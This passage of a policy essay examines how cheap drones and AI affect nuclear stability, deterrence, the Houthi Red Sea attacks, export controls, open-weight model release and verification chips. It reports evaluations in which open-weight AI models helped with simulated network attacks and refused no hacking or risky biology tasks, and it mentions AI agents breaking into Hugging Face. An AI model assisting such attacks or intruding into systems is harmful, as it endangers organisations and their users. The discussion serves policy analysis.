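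Leaders might also misunderstand an attack. Many radars, satellites and communication networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so attacking them to win a conventional battle may look like preparation for a nuclear strike. Talmadge's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017) examines how this could happen in a war between China and the United States. American attacks could put China's retaliatory forces at risk, and Chinese leaders under wartime stress might reasonably suspect that this was the aim. They might then see a limited nuclear attack as their least bad option, despite China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

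The same Russian bombers and crews can fire either conventional or nuclear cruise missiles, so Ukraine could not destroy the bombers used for conventional strikes without also destroying part of Russia's nuclear force. Moscow apparently understood why Ukraine wanted to hit them, which may have made the attack less alarming than the same losses would be in a war with the United States.

Trinkunas and Lin also worry about time. People under pressure rely on mental shortcuts, and new technology can leave them with more information and less time to assess it. False alarms were dangerous long before AI. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a bear at the fence of a Minnesota base set off alarms across the region, and an airfield in Wisconsin mistakenly sounded the alarm for the start of war. An officer realised the mistake before nuclear-armed interceptors took off. In 1983, a Soviet system reported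 an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false.

Cheap drones do not always shorten the time for a decision. A quadcopter launched from beside a base gives almost no warning, but a Shahed-type drone takes more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometres, far longer than a ballistic missile. Slow drones are poorly suited to a surprise attack on a whole nuclear force, because the first hits would alert the bases that had not yet been struck.

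Trinkunas and Lin admit that the same technologies could make a crisis more stable. Better sensors could give leaders more time, and software could help them separate signals from noise. Many small satellites would be harder to knock out than a few big ones, and a state could feed false data to the systems searching for its mobile launchers. Precise conventional weapons also give leaders a way to respond without using nuclear weapons. The roundtable's contributors are still collectively pessimistic about the short and medium term.

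### Machine speed and confidence

In the earlier *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, deterrence and escalation. According to GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, he focused on the possibility that these weapons will fight faster and that people will have less control over what they do. NTI's *Risky Business* reports that Horowitz saw a potentially large risk to crisis stability from autonomy in conventional forces, because a country that fights at machine speed can also lose faster. Leaders who fear losing before they have time to think may decide in advance to launch on warning.

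In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), Altmann and Sauer are more pessimistic. They expect autonomous weapons to spread easily and start an arms race that makes crises less stable. Horowitz is less certain in his 2026 essay. He points out that nuclear states already plan for rapid conventional defeat, and that armed forces want reliable weapons and close control over nuclear ones. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

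Horowitz thinks the outcome depends most on how confident a state is that its nuclear forces would survive an attack. A confident state has little reason to give AI dangerous jobs, but a less confident one, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be tempted to automate a nuclear response. He expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new and people trust it too much. After accidents, he expects them to trust it too little, until experience teaches them what it can do. These are predictions, because there is hardly any evidence yet of how states will use AI in their nuclear forces.

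If he is right, cheap mass could be dangerous even where it can't destroy a second-strike force. A government that saw footage of Spiderweb might overestimate the threat drones pose to its own launchers and adopt a more dangerous nuclear posture. Small nuclear powers are the most likely to react this way, because they have fewer weapons and often lack a large submarine fleet.

### Does technology cause escalation?

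In a later paper, *Emerging technology and intra-war escalation risks*, Talmadge (2019) examines three Cold War cases and mostly rejects the idea that technology drives wars to escalate when they otherwise would not. She concludes that technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely sufficient. Kroenig (2021), in *Will Emerging Technology Cause Nuclear War?*, also treats politics as more important than technology. He argues that new technology in American and allied hands would probably reinforce stability, though Russia and China are unlikely to find that reassuring.

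Talmadge's two works are compatible. New weapons can make it possible to threaten China's nuclear forces, but a war has to begin first, and leaders have to choose how to fight it. Spiderweb fits this account because the drones made the attack possible, and Russia had political reasons not to escalate. But nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so leaders held back in every case since then, including Spiderweb. Such cases can show that technology did not force leaders to use nuclear weapons, but not what it would take for it to do so.

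### A deterrent made of many small weapons

Cheap mass can also strengthen deterrence, because a force scattered over many places is hard to destroy in a surprise attack. Suppose a state hides 10,000 long-range drones at 500 sites, with 20 at each. An enemy that finds and destroys 400 of the sites still faces 2,000 drones. If 10 to 20 percent get through, 200 to 400 hit their targets. If the state had kept its whole strike force at ten air bases, the enemy would have needed only ten successful attacks to destroy it.

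Like secure second-strike forces, scattered drones reduce the pressure on both sides to strike first. But drones can deter an enemy only if it knows they exist, so the state must advertise its strength while hiding where the drones are.

A drone force is still a poor substitute for nuclear weapons. If each drone carries 50 kilograms of explosive, 400 hits deliver 20 tonnes, whereas the bomb dropped on Hiroshima had the force of about 15,000 tonnes of TNT. A weaker state with drones can threaten only to make a war long and expensive. As Taiwan's planners hope, that may deter an aggressor counting on a quick, cheap victory, but it is less likely to deter one prepared to accept heavy losses.

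Trinkunas and Lin write that Russia's nuclear weapons have not deterred Ukraine from inflicting more than a million Russian casualties, effectively neutralising the Black Sea Fleet and bombing Russian oil facilities. Stratfor writes that cheap drones have narrowed the gap in power between the two countries, but only because Ukraine also had money, allies, a flexible military and a population willing to endure losses. It adds that the advantage may fade, because the larger power can copy the drones and find countermeasures.

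This evidence doesn't show that drones can prevent a war. Ukraine had no large drone force when Russia invaded in 2022, so we can't know from its experience whether one would have deterred Russia. Iran did have a large stock of drones and missiles in February 2026, and the United States and Israel attacked it anyway. Gottemoeller advises countries that are thinking of building nuclear weapons to invest in conventional defences instead, but Iran's government could reasonably conclude from the attack that it needs nuclear weapons.

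### The stability-instability paradox

Even if cheap weapons help prevent large wars, they may encourage small ones. The stability-instability paradox is the idea that when two rivals can both retaliate with nuclear weapons, each may feel freer to start limited conflicts because it expects the other to avoid nuclear war. Trinkunas and Lin's example is Pakistan, whose nuclear weapons have so far deterred major Indian retaliation for attacks by armed groups that Pakistan sponsors. In May 2025 the two countries attacked targets deep inside each other's territory, in what Gottemoeller calls their most serious conventional conflict this century.

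Cheap drones give such rivals more ways to hurt each other without risking pilots or sending troops across a border. Trinkunas and Lin see a benefit in this because states can achieve important military results without provoking nuclear retaliation. This helps Ukraine defend itself against an invasion, but an aggressor can use drones in the same way.

More frequent attacks can raise the overall risk of nuclear war even if each one is less likely to cause it. If two nuclear rivals exchange 20 limited attacks over a decade, and each has a 1 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk is about 18 percent. If drones cut the risk of each attack to half a percent but the rivals make 100 attacks, the total rises to about 39 percent. These numbers are invented, and real risks would change as each side learned how the other responds. But a long series of attacks without escalation, such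 as the one Russia and Ukraine have had, is less reassuring if it persuades other states to take the same risk more often.

Rivals could agree on limits. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, so that each side could explain an accident before the other retaliated. Every New Year's Day, India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear facilities they promise not to attack. In Foreign Affairs, Gottemoeller suggests extending such promises to all military nuclear facilities.

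Spiderweb shows why a promise to spare nuclear bombers would be difficult to secure. It would have protected the aircraft that were firing cruise missiles at Ukraine, so Kyiv would have had little reason to make it. Missile submarines and silos would be easier to exempt, since states do not normally use them in conventional wars. A government that wanted the same protection for its bombers would probably have to stop using them for conventional attacks.

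## What happens when many states and armed groups have it, and can the spread be slowed?

Deterrence works less well among many states and armed groups than between two rivals. Attempts to slow the spread of drones and AI models seem to delay it by weeks or months at best. Even a short delay helps if defenders use it to fix their weaknesses. A rival may fear that the leader will use the time to get further ahead, but mainly when the controls are on chips.

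### More holders, more quarrels

A threat of retaliation works if the attacker expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose the attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation. If *p* is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, the expected loss is 50*p*, which exceeds the gain when *p* is above 20 percent. A government with one serious enemy rarely has that much doubt about who attacked it, but it might if a dozen states and armed groups own the same drone. It could retaliate on weaker evidence, but then it would sometimes punish the wrong party, and a suspect that expects to be blamed anyway has less reason to hold back.

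Now suppose the attacker would lose only 8 from retaliation. It then gains from attacking even if the victim is certain who did it. An armed group with few factories, no power stations and leaders in hiding is in roughly this position.

The number of possible conflicts also grows faster than the number of holders. Among *n* holders, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs could clash, or 1 pair for two holders, 45 for ten and 190 for twenty. Most pairs have no quarrel, so the danger grows more slowly than the number of pairs. But each new holder is likely to add a quarrel, because states and groups usually acquire weapons when they have an enemy. Weapons bought for one opponent can also alarm another. India arms against both China and Pakistan, and neither can be sure which Indian drones are meant for the other.

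Open-weight AI models make attackers especially hard to identify. A company that sells access to a closed model can watch for misuse and ban customers, but, as AISI points out, people can run downloaded copies of an open-weight model on private systems that nobody monitors. TechInformed reports that British and American agencies tested one such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. It completed 17 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone told it to and gave it access to the network. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping. If an attack shuts down a hospital's network, the suspects therefore include anyone who can rent enough chips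 to run the model.

### The Houthis and the Red Sea

In November 2023 the Houthis, who control much of northern Yemen, said they would attack Israeli ships in the Red Sea in response to Israel's attacks in Gaza. They later widened their targets. By March 2025 they had attacked commercial vessels 145 times and American warships 174 times, according to the White House's *President Trump Is Standing Up to Terrorism and Protecting International Commerce* (2025). That is about two attacks a week on commercial vessels, on a route that normally carries 10 to 15 percent of the world's seaborne trade.

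Shipping companies began sending container ships around Africa in December 2023, before they knew how accurate the Houthis would become. Axios' *Undeterred Houthi attacks squeeze international trade* (2024) cites an American intelligence report that container traffic through the Red Sea had fallen by about 90 percent by mid-February. MarineLink's *Suez Canal Container Ship Transits Rebound* (2026) reports figures from BIMCO, a shipping association, showing that container capacity through the Suez Canal averaged 11 percent of its 2023 level from early February 2024 to mid-2026. BIMCO estimates that the longer route raised world demand for container ships by about 10 percent, because each voyage ties up a ship for longer.

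The Houthis spent far less on weapons than their attacks cost world shipping. If each of the 319 attacks had used ten Shaheds at $35,000 each, the total would have been about $110 million. Colonel Davis put the added cost to shipping at $200 billion, well over a thousand times as much.

Navies paid more than the Houthis but far less than shippers. Task & Purpose's *In 15 months, the Navy fired more air defense missiles* reports that the US Navy fired nearly 400 munitions in the Red Sea between October 2023 and January 2025. They included 120 SM-2 missiles, at up to $2.5 million each, and 80 SM-6s, at about $4.3 million each. Those 200 missiles cost at most about $640 million, a small part of the $5 billion a year that Davis says the United States spent on the campaign. By mid-2024 the Navy was using cheaper missiles against drones.

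CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* warns against judging these interceptions by price alone. Shiffer (2024), in *Calculating The True Value of Air Defence*, would instead count the ships that survive and the sea lanes that stay open. By that standard the navies only half succeeded, because they protected many of the ships that used the Red Sea, but most container ships had stopped using it.

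The United States also tried punishment. According to CTC Sentinel (2025), it began bombing the Houthis on 15 March 2025 to restore freedom of navigation and stopped 52 days later, when they agreed to leave American ships alone. The Media Line's *As Israeli Defenses Fail, Analysts Tell TML How Houthi Attacks Drain Billions* reports that more than 800 strikes had not stopped the attacks before that agreement. The Houthis said they would keep attacking Israel, according to ACLED, a group that tracks armed conflicts. Most container ships do not fly the American flag, so the agreement did not cover them, and another fourteen months passed before the alliance of Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd announced the first of the returns to Suez that BIMCO describes.

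Shippers' tolerance for risk seems to have risen since then. On 26 July 2026, after the Houthis attacked Saudi oil installations, only eleven commodity vessels passed through the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, the fewest in months (Tan 2026, *Red Sea shipping slows after Houthi attack on Saudi Arabia, data shows*). Container lines still kept coming back, and in October Suez capacity passed half its 2023 level for the first time since the attacks began.

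The Houthis announced what they were doing, so identifying the attacker was not the main difficulty. The case is better evidence of the other two problems. Retaliation did not hurt the Houthis enough to stop them, and an agreement with one enemy left them free to attack the others. Pressure on their Iranian suppliers could not fully solve this, since Horowitz and Schwartz report that the Houthis also build their own versions of the Shahed. But few armed groups could repeat the campaign, because few are based beside a narrow strait that carries much of the world's trade.

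### Could cheap drones kill on the scale of a nuclear or chemical weapon?

*Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, an essay for a national security audience, argues that large numbers of small autonomous drones could become a new weapon of mass destruction. Military drones still need human pilots largely because it is hard to tell friend from enemy, see through camouflage and damage armoured vehicles. An attacker who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would not face most of these problems. According to the essay, such weapons would probably appeal less to great powers, which already have nuclear weapons, than to weaker states looking for a deterrent. It also warns about state-backed terrorists.

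Indiscriminate killing does need less sophisticated software than fighting on a battlefield, but that does not make an attack on a whole city easy to organise. Ukraine's security service needed eighteen months to get 117 drones close to Russian bomber bases, even with a government's money and trained agents. A group planning to attack a city would have to buy, test, store and move far more drones while hiding from the police. Horowitz's work on suicide bombing also suggests that a low price does not make an armed group able or willing to adopt a new way of fighting.

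Supply and defences would limit an attack too. Most drone parts come from China, and an unusually large order can attract attention. The essay estimates that 75 percent of today's drones never reach their targets, but argues that jamming will not work on a drone that guides itself and that a city has too many approaches for nets and interceptors to cover. Both points are fair, but self-guided drones were still often less reliable than drones flown by good pilots when Russian engineers turned to fibre-optic cable instead.

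A small group would therefore find it much easier to carry out an ordinary terrorist attack with drones than one comparable to a nuclear attack. A state could overcome most of the organisational and supply problems, but it would also have cities and an army to lose, so the threat of retaliation should deter it. The worst case is probably a state that supplies a group and expects that nobody will be able to prove it. The essay leaves open whether the technology will take five, ten or fifteen years to mature.

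### Withholding chips and drone parts

Export controls work best on things that few companies can make, such as advanced AI chips. The American chip restrictions of November 2026 seem to have started to slow Chinese developers. If press forecasts of a nine-month lag are right, the restrictions and the crackdown on distillation will together have added two to six months to the lags of three to seven months measured in 2026.

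Chip controls delay the spread less when banned chips leak through. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips. Despite the controls, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model at hacking when the two governments tested it. The controls also cost American chipmakers sales and give China a stronger reason to make its own chips.

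Controls on drone parts have a worse record. The drone essay points out that sanctions on semiconductors did not stop Russia from mass-producing weapons, because consumer goods contain the same components. Russia went from buying Shaheds to making thousands of drones a month while under sanctions. A government also can't easily object when another country buys motors and batteries, since the buyer can say they are for farming or filming.

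China could do much more than the United States to restrict drone parts, because it makes most of them. Its sanctions forced Skydio to ration batteries. But a general Chinese cut-off would hurt Ukraine at least as much as the Houthis, because Ukraine depends on these parts to defend itself and the Houthis need far fewer.

### Blocking distillation

An AI company can make distillation harder by watching for customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, closing their accounts and hiding some of a model's reasoning. Z.ai's delayed flagship is one sign that this works. Kimi K3's weakness at hacking may be another. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 was so far behind the American models on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. This is probably because, if a closed model refuses to write exploits, a model trained on its answers can't learn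 the skill from it. NIST's estimate of K3's cyber ability is uncertain, though, because it is based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

If that explanation is correct, the barrier lasted about three months. In October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Kimi describes as the same model with much more of the training that comes after learning to predict text. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 had solved 33.3 percent of the tasks, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained with no restrictions solved 90.5 percent. The announcement credits large-scale practice on tasks, which a follower can do for itself if it has enough chips. Blocking distillation can therefore delay a well-funded developer from learning a particular skill, but not for long. It also burdens honest customers, who get less information from the model and face more checks on what they do with it.

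### Holding back the weights

A company can fix a released model's safeguards or withdraw the model as long as it keeps the weights private, even if it plans to publish them later. AISI emphasises that publishing the weights ends both options permanently. The remaining protection is weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks that SaferAI, a non-profit, gave it, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. A licence deters only people who worry about being sued, so it adds little protection even when it is restrictive, as Moonshot's licence for K3's weights is, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

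Openness has real benefits. AISI lists privacy, low cost, freedom to adapt a model, and safety research that needs access to the weights. Users also know that the developer can't change or withdraw the model later. The best example of openness helping defenders is Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which used the open model GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in during the summer of 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

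Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro only twelve days after launching it. A developer that holds back its weights for longer delays the spread only until another company releases a comparable open-weight model, so a long delay requires nearly all the leading developers to agree. Governments are not close to arranging this. The Next Web reports that a voluntary American scheme for reviewing models apparently does not cover open ones, and that Chinese rules focus more on political content than on hacking or biology.

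### Removing dangerous training data

Moonshot tried to reduce the danger by removing material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before releasing the weights. The released model solved 81 percent of the tasks on Moonshot's exploit test instead of 90.5 percent. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) calls Moonshot's description of the process frank and unusual for a product launch.

Removing the data had a small effect. It erased fewer than ten of the 57 percentage points that K3.1 Pro had gained over K3, which is roughly two weeks of progress at the average pace between the two models, about 19 points a month. The result looks a little better when measured by failures, which doubled from 9.5 to 19 percent of the tasks, but an attacker who fails with one flaw can usually try another.

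The effect was probably small because writing an exploit takes much the same skills as finding and fixing bugs, which Moonshot wanted to keep. The released model scored 65.7 percent on a demanding test of coding agents, within a point of Claude Opus 5.5, so any harm to its ordinary coding was probably small. Filtering may work better for subjects that overlap less with everyday work. It is also harder to undo than training a model to refuse, because somebody has to teach the model the missing material. But much of the material about hacking is public, and anyone with the weights can train the model on it.

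DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test. An attacker could download that model instead, so Moonshot's cut may have gained defenders no time. The cut may still matter if DeepSeek and the others follow Moonshot's example.

### The preparation window

AISI describes a leader's months ahead as preparation time, which defenders can use to strengthen their systems. Suppose attackers get a new ability *L* months after defenders learn about it, and an organisation takes *M* months to protect itself. If *M* is longer than *L*, the organisation is exposed for:

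*M* − *L* months

If *L* is four months, a company that needs five is exposed for one month, and a hospital that needs 24 is exposed for 20. A measure that adds two months to *L* ends the company's exposure but leaves the hospital exposed for 18 months. Extra time therefore helps quick organisations most, and slow ones need money and staff more than they need more time.

The most important use of a preparation window so far concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that each company, while separately testing unreleased models, had found mathematical flaws in some cryptographic methods used online. The companies do not consider the flaws an immediate danger to the public. The flaws do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which cover newer methods that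 use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum computers.

The companies told the US government before the public, have restricted access to the findings, and are not publishing their methods. They also now plan to switch their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, rather than several years from now. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" the same change. Eight large technology companies supported the government's advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

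The timetable is tight because the end of June 2027 is nearly seven months after the announcement, about as long as the longest lag in hacking measured in 2026. Some of the window had already passed by December, and outsiders cannot tell how much because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret. If two companies could find such weaknesses separately, a third probably can too. Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge that "American labs are not the only research labs".

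Announcing the discoveries could also shorten the window, since knowing that something is possible often helps others to do it. But without an announcement, most organisations would have had no reason to hurry. The companies compromised by saying that weaknesses exist and naming the fix, without saying where to look. That seems reasonable, although it can't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored, if the weaknesses affect the methods that encrypted them.

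### Does slowing the spread make war less likely?

People who want to slow the spread have two main arguments. The first is that if ten states and groups have a weapon instead of twenty, 45 pairs could clash instead of 190, and attacks are easier to trace. The second is that delay gives defenders time. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI quote, cautions that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That is an argument against slowing the leader's research, but the leader could continue its research and keep the results from others.

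The main argument against slowing the spread is that it prolongs the leader's monopoly, and rivals may fear that monopoly enough to attack. The cryptography case shows how quickly this fear could arise. Other governments have learned that Washington knows about weaknesses in systems they may use. They have only its word, and that of two American companies, that it is using the time to repair those systems rather than to read their messages.

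The weight of this objection depends on whom a control is meant to stop. Chip controls mainly affect a country that wants to build the best models and run them in huge numbers, which in practice means China. They do little to stop an armed group, which needs only a few chips to run a downloaded model. Chip controls therefore carry most of the risk of frightening a nuclear power while doing the least to limit how many states and armed groups have the technology.

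Removing training data and delaying the release of weights can keep an ability from armed groups without taking it from the state where the model was built. Moonshot trained a version of its model that scored 90.5 percent, so the Chinese government could presumably still get that ability after the public received the weaker version. Neither China nor the United States loses anything if the Houthis have to use a worse model. Rivals should therefore find these controls easier to agree on, though the controls have gained very little time so far.

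### Chips that can prove how they are used

If chip controls do frighten a rival, the leader might offer proof that it is not preparing to dominate. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose building the proof into the hardware. Each AI chip would carry a second, smaller processor in a tamper-resistant casing. That processor could certify, for example, that nobody had used the chip to train a model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the work. A stricter version would block forbidden work.

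Aarne and Petrie describe two kinds of promise that such chips could support. One would preserve the balance of power by capping the computing power that goes into each side's models, requiring the leader to share its models, or letting each side switch off some of the other's chips. The other would let the leader keep advancing as long as it did not undermine anyone's nuclear deterrent or deploy powerful new offensive weapons. Leaders would prefer the second. A state that has fallen behind has reason to insist on the first while it can still bargain, because it might be too weak to object by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared.

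Each side would also have to trust the chip. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a chip that relies on cryptographic proofs would invite the same suspicion. They suggest that the two sides design the chip together, or that it contain two processors, one from each side, and lock if their results differ.

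Inspectors would test a random sample of finished chips. If they examine a share *s* of them, the chance of catching at least one of *n* doctored chips is:

1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 doctored chips, but only about a 10 percent chance of detecting a batch of 100. A state would need a large number of doctored chips to train a leading model in secret, so sampling is a useful defence against secret training. But stealing a finished model might take just one doctored chip, which inspectors would almost certainly miss.

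The scheme also has to deal with the many ordinary chips that already exist. Capping computing power would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same amount. Aarne and Petrie call parts of their proposal speculative. They expect that armed groups could still get small amounts of unregistered computing power, so the proposal would do more to reassure great powers than to restrain those groups.

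Drones are harder still, because a chip may not be able to detect that it is flying a drone, let alone whether the drone is carrying parcels or bombs. Aarne and Petrie consider a more traditional agreement for drones, in which states promise not to build enormous new fleets. Other governments could check compliance without special chips, since large factories and stockpiles are hard to hide. But a country with a million delivery drones could keep that promise and still convert them into weapons in a war.
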